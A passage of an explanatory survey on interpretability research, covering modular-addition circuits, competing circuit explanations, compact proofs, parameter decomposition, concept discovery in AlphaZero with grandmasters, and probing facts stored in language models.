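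They then ablated (removed) parts of the network to see what changed. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss (the network's prediction error), while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the ten directions in the neuron activations halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing.

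Keeping only the key frequencies in the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent. This suggests that the rest is mostly noise, but it also means that the recovered algorithm is slightly better at addition than the network, and so is not an exact copy of it. Similarly, TREPAN's trees were sometimes right where their networks were wrong.

The algorithm also explained a puzzle about training. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy shot up. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the five key frequencies, and the training loss without them. They found three phases:

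- **Up to 1,400 passes:** the network memorised the training pairs.
- **1,400 to 9,400 passes:** the five-frequency algorithm formed, while the loss on new pairs stayed high.
- **9,400 to 14,000 passes:** the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Someone who watched only the accuracy would have missed 8,000 passes of steady progress.

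*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the neurons produce the required cosines and sines, and tries to explain this step as a form of numerical integration. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) tested Nanda and colleagues' account against a set of formal axioms, two of which the original evidence had not addressed. The account satisfied all of them, but some results indicated that it did not fully capture the network's behaviour.

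### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used a different algorithm. They call the one described above the Clock. It has to multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, which attention makes possible. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it always weighted the two inputs equally, the network seemed to average the two points on each circle instead. The average lies inside the circle, at

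cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Neurons can easily compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so they can double the angle without multiplying the inputs. The resulting algorithm, the Pizza, gives each answer a score of about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

for each frequency.

Both algorithms give the right answer the highest score, but the Pizza's scores also depend on the difference between the inputs. For example, 50 + 80 and 65 + 65 both equal 17 modulo 113. With the five frequencies above at equal strength, the Clock would give 17 a score of 5 for both sums, while the Pizza would give it 5 for 65 + 65 and 3.88 for 50 + 80. When one circle at a time was isolated in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

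The Pizza algorithm is less reliable for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because their average is close to the centre. With a single circle, the network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, but several circles together could make up for each other's errors. Many networks appeared to use neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers.

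In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. They examined hundreds of networks, and two that Zhong's team had published. Whether the attention was fixed or learned, the signals entering the neurons formed the disc expected from adding the two points. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, the cosine formula can still describe the scores of Nanda's network, but the explanation of how the network combines the angles needs revising.

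*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a more abstract description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for instance, that any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainder is 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13, the number must be 10. Because 113 is prime, it can't be split into factors like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, such as 17 and 25 at frequency 14. Only the right answer scores highly on every circle. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, so whether they count as different depends on how detailed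 the description is.

Researchers can also miss a structure because of how they label the numbers. Earlier work on networks that multiply modulo a prime found that they used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that a pattern appears after relabelling the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so each can be labelled by its exponent. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents, and the network's method reduces to addition.

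### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Even a single network can have many incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the same function as *f*. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

The researchers began with a common test. They kept one part of the network, called a circuit, deleted the rest and checked whether the circuit still gave the right answers. Eighty-five different circuits passed. The researchers then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

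A second test starts with a candidate algorithm, matches its intermediate steps to groups of neurons and checks each match by replacing those neurons' activations with ones from another input. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, with 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of readings.

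An algorithm that passes such tests is compatible with the network but may not be the one the network uses. The ablations of Nanda's network are good evidence that the five frequencies matter, but they can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both could use those frequencies. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to edit the network, because two accounts that predict the same answers now may predict different ones after the weights change. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. They note that their networks are far simpler than language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

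### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

One stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding by how short a proof of the model's accuracy it allows, and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the model's true accuracy.

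Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Their attention to a number increased by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its size, and they copied the number that received the most attention.

A proof that requires no understanding of the network consists of running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. Even shorter proofs group many small numbers together, using the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of each number.

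| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the network's structure | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees much less because a proof has to allow for the worst possible behaviour of anything the explanation leaves out. The method can therefore expose a poor explanation that would pass an ordinary ablation test. Among some proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better.

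Worst-case reasoning is also the method's main weakness. Small unexplained errors in several matrices may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof that can't show this must assume they add up, which can make the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, a difficulty similar to the limit on short faithful explanations.

Compact proofs can help researchers choose between competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied such proofs to networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Its explanation allowed shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than earlier explanations did. But researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle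 to using them on larger models.

### Splitting the weights of larger models

Nanda and colleagues also did much of their analysis by hand. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to automate the first step by splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. The network should use only a few parts for each input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. In the loan network, the weights that copy the applicant's age would form one part, which no decision depends on.

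Two versions of parameter decomposition appeared in 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that attribution-based parameter decomposition keeps the parts with the highest attribution scores for each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition is more practical because it uses simpler parts and trains a second network to predict which ones each input needs. Researchers first tested these methods on toy models and later applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

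Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

Each part uᵢvᵢᵀ responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the outgoing ones, and Δ is a small remainder. For every position in a text, a second network gives each part an importance *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply each part by a number between *g* and 1 and penalise any resulting change in the model's output. A part can therefore shrink by any amount when *g* is 0 and not at all when *g* is 1.

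The stochastic method chooses these multipliers at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the most damaging ones. For example, two parts might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output. A test that always removed them together would miss that both parts matter.

The method split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained active. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text. The next table compares the resulting losses with the original model's. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

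| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Quality therefore drops much more than the small rise in loss suggests. The decomposition also fails when a search looks for damaging combinations of parts. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Some parts that the method labels unnecessary therefore matter in combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack.

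Bushnaq and colleagues could still use the parts to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between words like "his" and "her", and they changed its predictions about emotions by editing the weights by hand. Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, so *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) recovers only the parts that process a chosen set of data.

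Researchers have recovered individual mechanisms in much larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, rather than separate mechanisms for months, weekdays and hours.

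## Chess concepts that AlphaZero had and grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, plays chess better than any person and learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its weights may therefore hold knowledge that nobody has, whereas the networks in the previous case did sums whose answers the researchers already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to four of the world's best players. They had published a longer preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

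AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result of the game. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, runs the network on many positions that could follow and uses the network's outputs to choose a move.

### Probes for human concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that people already have. They defined each concept as a function of the position. One function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score features such as king safety and come from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with handwritten evaluation rules.

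The team computed these values for up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained linear probes to predict them from AlphaZero's activations. They tested each probe on 30,000 other positions, and repeated this for every layer and many stages of AlphaZero's training. The probes predicted many human concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. For many concepts, the accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. The team also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from differences in piece counts alone, and after 128,000 steps the weight for each type of piece was close to its value in chess manuals.

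This method can't find a new concept, because someone has to write the function that labels the positions. TCAV has the same limitation, since its user supplies the examples. McGrath and colleagues saw signs that their list of concepts was incomplete. For most concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 layers, so the later layers were either selecting moves or computing things not on the list. The team also tried splitting the activations into factors without labels, but could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

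Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different chess network. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy.

### Finding a vector without labels

Schut and colleagues replaced human labels with AlphaZero's own choices. They kept positions from its games where two late versions of the network disagreed about the best move. The newer version was 75 Elo points stronger, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the older one. The differences between them must have developed late in training, so they are unlikely to be elementary.

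For each position, they compared the line of play that the search rated best with inferior lines from the same search. They ignored pairs with similar ratings, because the choice between those might be arbitrary. They assumed that some concept increases along the better line, and that a single direction in the activations represents it. (In a second version, the better line avoids something, and the inequality below is reversed.) The concept vector *v* is the solution to this problem:

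minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and all j ≤ T − 5

Here z⁺ₜ denotes the activations after *t* steps of the best line, which has *T* steps, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ denotes the activations at the same step of an inferior line that branches off at step *j*. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and minimising it tends to set most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer without getting stuck on a worse one.

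As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so a working version must require the better line to win by some margin. Take an invented layer with three activations, a margin of 1 and a single inferior line. Suppose the better line's activations exceed the inferior line's by these amounts:

| Step | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
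| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Used alone, the second activation fails at step 2, and the third fails at steps 1 and 3. The first works at every step, and the solution is v = (1, 0, 0).

Real layers are much larger. Layer 19, which Schut and colleagues used most, has 16,384 activations, while a line of play yields far fewer constraints. With so many numbers to adjust, a solver can almost always find a vector that satisfies the constraints, even if that vector is meaningless or applies only to the position it came from.

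The team therefore tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled, and the method found good vectors from relatively few examples. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, lists these concepts as types of piece, openings, Stockfish's terms and themes from a collection of strategic puzzles. The test shows that the optimisation can recover a concept when the examples share one. Nobody knew in advance whether the unlabelled vectors represented concepts, so the team had to filter them.

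### Can a weaker network learn it?

The first filter was teachability. If a vector represents a useful concept, a weaker player should be able to learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions.

Schut and colleagues searched for more positions in which the vector scored AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as an inferior one at every step. They called these positions prototypes. As the student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that understood chess but rarely found the right moves in the prototypes. It was the latest saved version that agreed with the final network's top move less than 20 per cent of the time. They trained it on some of the prototypes by minimising

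Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where KL measures how far apart two sets of move probabilities are, and the sum runs over the training prototypes *x*. Then they counted how often student and teacher picked the same top move in prototypes the student had not seen.

A student will probably improve after studying any positions with a much stronger teacher, so the team trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less than those trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

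This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate vectors, which suggests that most of them were accidents or of little use. The remaining vectors may not all represent distinct concepts, though, because students who studied a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students who studied random positions. Some prototypes may just be good teaching material.

### Is it missing from human games?

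A teachable concept may still be one that every grandmaster knows. To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran the network on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the main directions in each set of activations. Then they tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first *k* directions of each set:

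novelty = (error using *k* human directions) − (error using *k* AlphaZero directions)

For instance, suppose the concept vector is (0, 1), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The human direction can't rebuild any of the vector, so the squared error is 1. The AlphaZero direction leaves an error of 0.36, and the novelty is the difference, 0.64. The team kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

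They had also compared the two sets as a whole by the rank of their activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. They used rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. They took 17,184 positions from each source, more than the number of dimensions in any layer.

| Rank | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
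| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the human games, so at least 412 directions are missing from the human sample. The inputs from the two sets of games have almost the same rank, which Schut and colleagues take as a sign that the extra directions don't merely reflect a greater variety of positions. They looked for concepts in layers 19 and 23 because the gap was largest there.

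This is weaker evidence of superhuman knowledge than it may seem. Two samples of human games might also differ in rank, and comparing them would show how unusual a gap of 5 per cent is. The ranks alone also can't rule out that the human sample contains directions that AlphaZero's lacks. More importantly, the ranks and the novelty score both measure what happens in games, and players can know an idea that they seldom get to use. The novelty score may also slightly favour AlphaZero's directions, since the concept vectors came from its games.

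### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position before White's ninth move. The grandmaster who received this puzzle moved White's undeveloped bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre.

AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all. Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. White gets no immediate win in return and goes on developing pieces. White stands better at the end of this line, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were still on h7.

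In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn next to White's own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and later called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to exploit an opponent's weaknesses and reach long-term goals, often by placing pieces better. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. To learn more, they drew a graph linking the vector to labelled concepts, and found connections with White's space and with recapturing material. Grandmasters know all these ideas. The new part may be their combination, or AlphaZero's readiness to use it in positions where people follow other principles. The method produces a vector and a set of positions, but not a definition that a reader could check against a new position.

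### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants had all held world championship titles of some kind. The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. Each grandmaster got different concepts, 13 in all. Each had 24 to 32 different puzzles to solve, or 36 to 48 counting the first set twice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

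| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. On the concept with the bishop move, one grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before seeing the lines and two of four afterwards.

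The grandmasters' comments were favourable. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a position as "very complicated". After seeing a solution, one still called the idea "hard to spot".

### Did they learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept, and the results support no more than that. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The reported standard error of 0.12 would make the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept very unlikely to be chance, but it looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That would still be fairly good evidence of improvement if the 13 concepts were independent, but they are not fully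 independent because three or four came from each player.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the grandmaster study had no control group. The student networks were compared with students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines for random positions, or studied one set of concepts before solving puzzles about another. The participants may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for surprising moves anyway. That is plausible, but one grandmaster initially found none of 12 solutions and could have improved a lot just by learning what kind of test it was.

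At least one participant may already have been familiar with AlphaZero's style. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik co-authored the 2022 study by McGrath and colleagues, for which he analysed games between versions of AlphaZero.

A player can also find the correct move without understanding the concept, or understand the concept and still miss the move. The Lichess article makes the second point about the bishop puzzle. Strong players know that provoking a pawn to h6 can be useful, but to see that it matters here, they have to calculate as far as the queen sacrifice and judge the result with the pawn on each square. They may have missed the move because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues instead suggest that people have fixed habits about which ideas suit which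 positions, while AlphaZero switches between ideas more freely. The scores fit both explanations. The grandmasters' written thoughts on each puzzle are better evidence of understanding than the scores, but the team published only selected comments.

The grandmasters' results also don't show that AlphaZero itself uses the concept vectors. Both filters test whether a vector picks out useful and unusual positions, and neither involves changing AlphaZero's activations. A direction may be readable without influencing the output, as the age direction in the loan network was. The preprint does include an amplification test, which strengthens a vector in the activations, but the team did not use it to select the concepts they taught. The grandmasters could therefore have learned something useful from well-chosen puzzles even if the vectors used to select those puzzles played no part in AlphaZero's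 decisions.

Finally, the method assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction and each plan to one concept. Schut and colleagues accept that it will miss concepts with a more complicated representation. The network that added modulo 113 had such a representation, because it placed the numbers around circles, and no single direction captures a position on a circle. But the assumption doesn't undermine a concept that has passed the other tests.

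### Later searches for chess knowledge

Later work has improved on parts of this method, but mostly for concepts that people can already name. For example, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies the layers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, but still measures concepts with Stockfish 8's handwritten terms.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, provide the interventions that the teaching study lacked. They split Leela's computation into learned features using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input, and a related tool for the attention steps. They then wrote a rule for what a feature seemed to detect and measured the feature's precision (how often the rule held when the feature was active) and recall (how often the feature was active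 when the rule held).

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The low recall in the last row means the feature covers only some of these threats, so the label is broader than the feature.

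To find which features matter for a move, the team removed them one at a time and recorded the change in the move's probability. In one position, White can checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to a defensive problem involving White's pawn on g2. This local explanation in terms of internal units exposes a mistake by the network, whereas Schut and colleagues had looked for superior knowledge. The checks still rely on rules that people wrote, so they can't confirm a feature that has no human description.

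*Chessformer* (2026) trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on the network Maia-3. Many features in a roughly unbiased sample were easy to interpret. But Maia-3 is designed to play like people, so it is a less promising place to look for ideas that humans lack.

Schut and colleagues taught concepts through examples, so they didn't need to put them into words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, try to describe concepts explicitly. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to propose each concept as a short computer program that returns true or false for any position. BinProp keeps a concept if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain why an engine prefers one move to another, BinProp selects concepts that tend to hold after the better move but not after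 the worse one.

These explanations are tested more strictly than the grandmasters were. The test includes new positions that follow the better and worse moves, as well as near misses, in which the player makes the better move but loses the advantage with a later mistake. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated good positions from bad ones but was also true of the near miss, so it did not explain the advantage. A concept's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the good positions, the bad positions and the near misses. Eight language models averaged between 3 and 17 per cent when asked directly for explanations, and between 17 and 30 per cent with BinProp.

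These scores are still low, and a high score would not show that an engine uses the concept, because BinProp does not examine the engine's internals. Most of the models also produced familiar ideas, such as having more material or both bishops. Fifteen titled players who compared explanations preferred BinProp's in 60 per cent of 232 responses (95 per cent confidence interval: 48 to 71 per cent).

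New knowledge must also spread to change how people play. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people will adopt a machine's strategy only if they can recognise it as better. It contrasts AlphaZero with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not yet given scientists new intuitions about them.

A future teaching study could be more convincing if it included near misses, positions that resemble the puzzles but where the concept doesn't apply. In the bishop puzzle, for example, researchers could alter the position so that provoking the pawn no longer helps. A grandmaster who had only learned to try surprising moves would probably still play the bishop to g5, while one who had understood the concept would play it to e3.

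## Facts stored in a language model

A fact is easier to check than a chess concept, because people can look it up. A language model that correctly completes "The founder of IKEA is" with "Ingvar Kamprad" may have stored the fact, or it may have inferred or guessed the name. A model that gives the wrong name may have stored the right one and failed to retrieve it. To find out what a model has stored, researchers have asked it questions, read its activations, and tried to find and rewrite single facts in its weights.

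### Filling in a blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), one of the earliest tests that query a model for facts. LAMA turned facts into sentences with one missing token (a word or part of a word) and scored each model by how highly it ranked the right token among a fixed set of candidates. Most of the facts were triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Because the blank holds a single token, LAMA could have tested for the country where Kamprad founded IKEA, but not for Kamprad's full name.

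BERT, an early language model from Google, did about as well on LAMA as some specialised systems. *CoLAKE* (2020) retested BERT and found that its first choice was right for 32.5 per cent of facts from the public database Wikidata and 11.4 per cent of facts about births and deaths.

How well a model seems to know facts depends heavily on how the question is worded. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that a LAMA score is only a lower bound on what the model knows, since the sentence may be a poor way to ask, and reports that a few examples in the prompt improved the results drastically. Changing the wording can also show that a model gave a right answer without knowing the fact. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added negations to LAMA's sentences, or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to the review *Relational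 World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), negations and irrelevant statements made BERT's accuracy fall sharply. If a model fills in "Sweden" both for where Kamprad founded IKEA and for where he did not, it has learned only that the words are associated.

### A model's answers as a database

LAMA covers only facts that someone thought to include. GPTKB asks open questions and uses the answers to decide what to ask next. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built the first version in four steps:

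1. Prompt the model for triples about one subject. They started with Vannevar Bush, an engineer who imagined linked collections of knowledge.
2. Have the model pick out the named entities, such as people, places and companies, among the objects of those triples.
3. Ask about each new entity in the same way, and repeat.
4. Merge duplicate relations, classes and people, and arrange the classes in a hierarchy.

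The process reached MIT after one step and Kyoto after three. If it reached IKEA, the model might return the triple "IKEA, founder, Ingvar Kamprad", and Kamprad would be the subject of the next round.

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with a stronger model. For the latest version, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed the method as well.

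| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75% | 94.5% |

The first version took 27 hours to build and the latest took 70 days. None of the sizes measures how much knowledge a model stores. For example, *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes that the first version came from a single run in English, which its builders stopped after ten rounds.

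The accuracy figures are not directly comparable either. For the first two versions, another language model compared samples of triples with snippets from five web pages. In 2024 it rated 61 per cent of the sampled triples as merely plausible and 7 per cent as false. For GPTKB 2.0, people checked 200 triples, and an automated judge with web search rated 92.8 per cent of 1,000 triples as true. That judge could read a description of each triple's subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the description, the share rated true falls to 80 per cent and the share rated false rises from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent.

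Some of the improvement comes from clearer statements. GPTKB 2.0 distinguishes the city of Munich from the film *Munich* by describing each entity and including the description in later prompts. A comparison version that relied on names alone listed 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the real number is 21. Stronger models also help. In a small 2024 comparison, web pages confirmed 38 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78 per cent of GPT-4o's.

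### Recall, invention and bookkeeping errors

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, collected 50 triples from GPTKB v1.5 that they could not verify. The object was wrong in 32 of them, though usually related to the right one. Nine had obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subjects, and nine had dubious relations, probably because of the merging step.

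That step had also merged "founder" with "founder of". If a language model correctly produced both "IKEA, founder, Kamprad" and "Kamprad, founder of, IKEA", the merge would introduce an error by changing the second triple to "Kamprad, founder, IKEA", and the database would list IKEA as the founder of Kamprad.

Other gaps do come from the model. GPTKB v1.5 records only 16 per cent of its marriages under both spouses. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing entries, it gave the right spouse 9 per cent of the time, no answer 13 per cent and a wrong answer otherwise. Likewise, a model may name the founder of a little-known company but fail to name the company when asked what that person founded.

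A language model's answers also vary when the same question is repeated. In 2024, GPTKB queried GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of those runs, the model returned about 21 triples. Those 52 runs produced 79 distinct triples, and each appeared in 14 of the 52 runs on average, although some of the triples differed only in wording.

The most serious difficulty is that recalled and invented facts look the same in the model's output. The first GPTKB contained made-up characters with serial numbers, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". Checking triples against the web removes many inventions, but it tests whether a statement is true, not whether the model had stored it. A false triple may repeat an error in the training text, and a true one may be a lucky guess, as when a model with no information about a small Swedish firm guesses that someone called Andersson founded it.

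GPTKB 2.0 attaches no evidence to its triples, and Hu and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the model's "factual beliefs". Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, argue more generally that a model's confident prediction is a judgement, which a knowledge store should not record as an observed fact.

### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked Volvo above BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, set out to measure what asking misses. For a question *q* and any method *S* of scoring answers, their measure of knowledge is

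K = (number of pairs in which S(q, right answer) > S(q, wrong answer)) / (number of pairs)

The pairs match every right answer with every plausible wrong one, and different phrasings of the right answer count separately. A model has full knowledge of a fact, relative to *S*, if K = 1. It has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

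The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They left out questions about founders, which they considered hard to guess but too poorly defined to grade. Another language model graded the sampled answers, and the researchers added the reference answer if it was not among them.

The table gives Gemma's scores for the bus. "Produce" is the probability of generating the answer, and "approve" is the probability that the model calls the answer correct when someone proposes it.

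| Answer | Produce | Approve | Probe |
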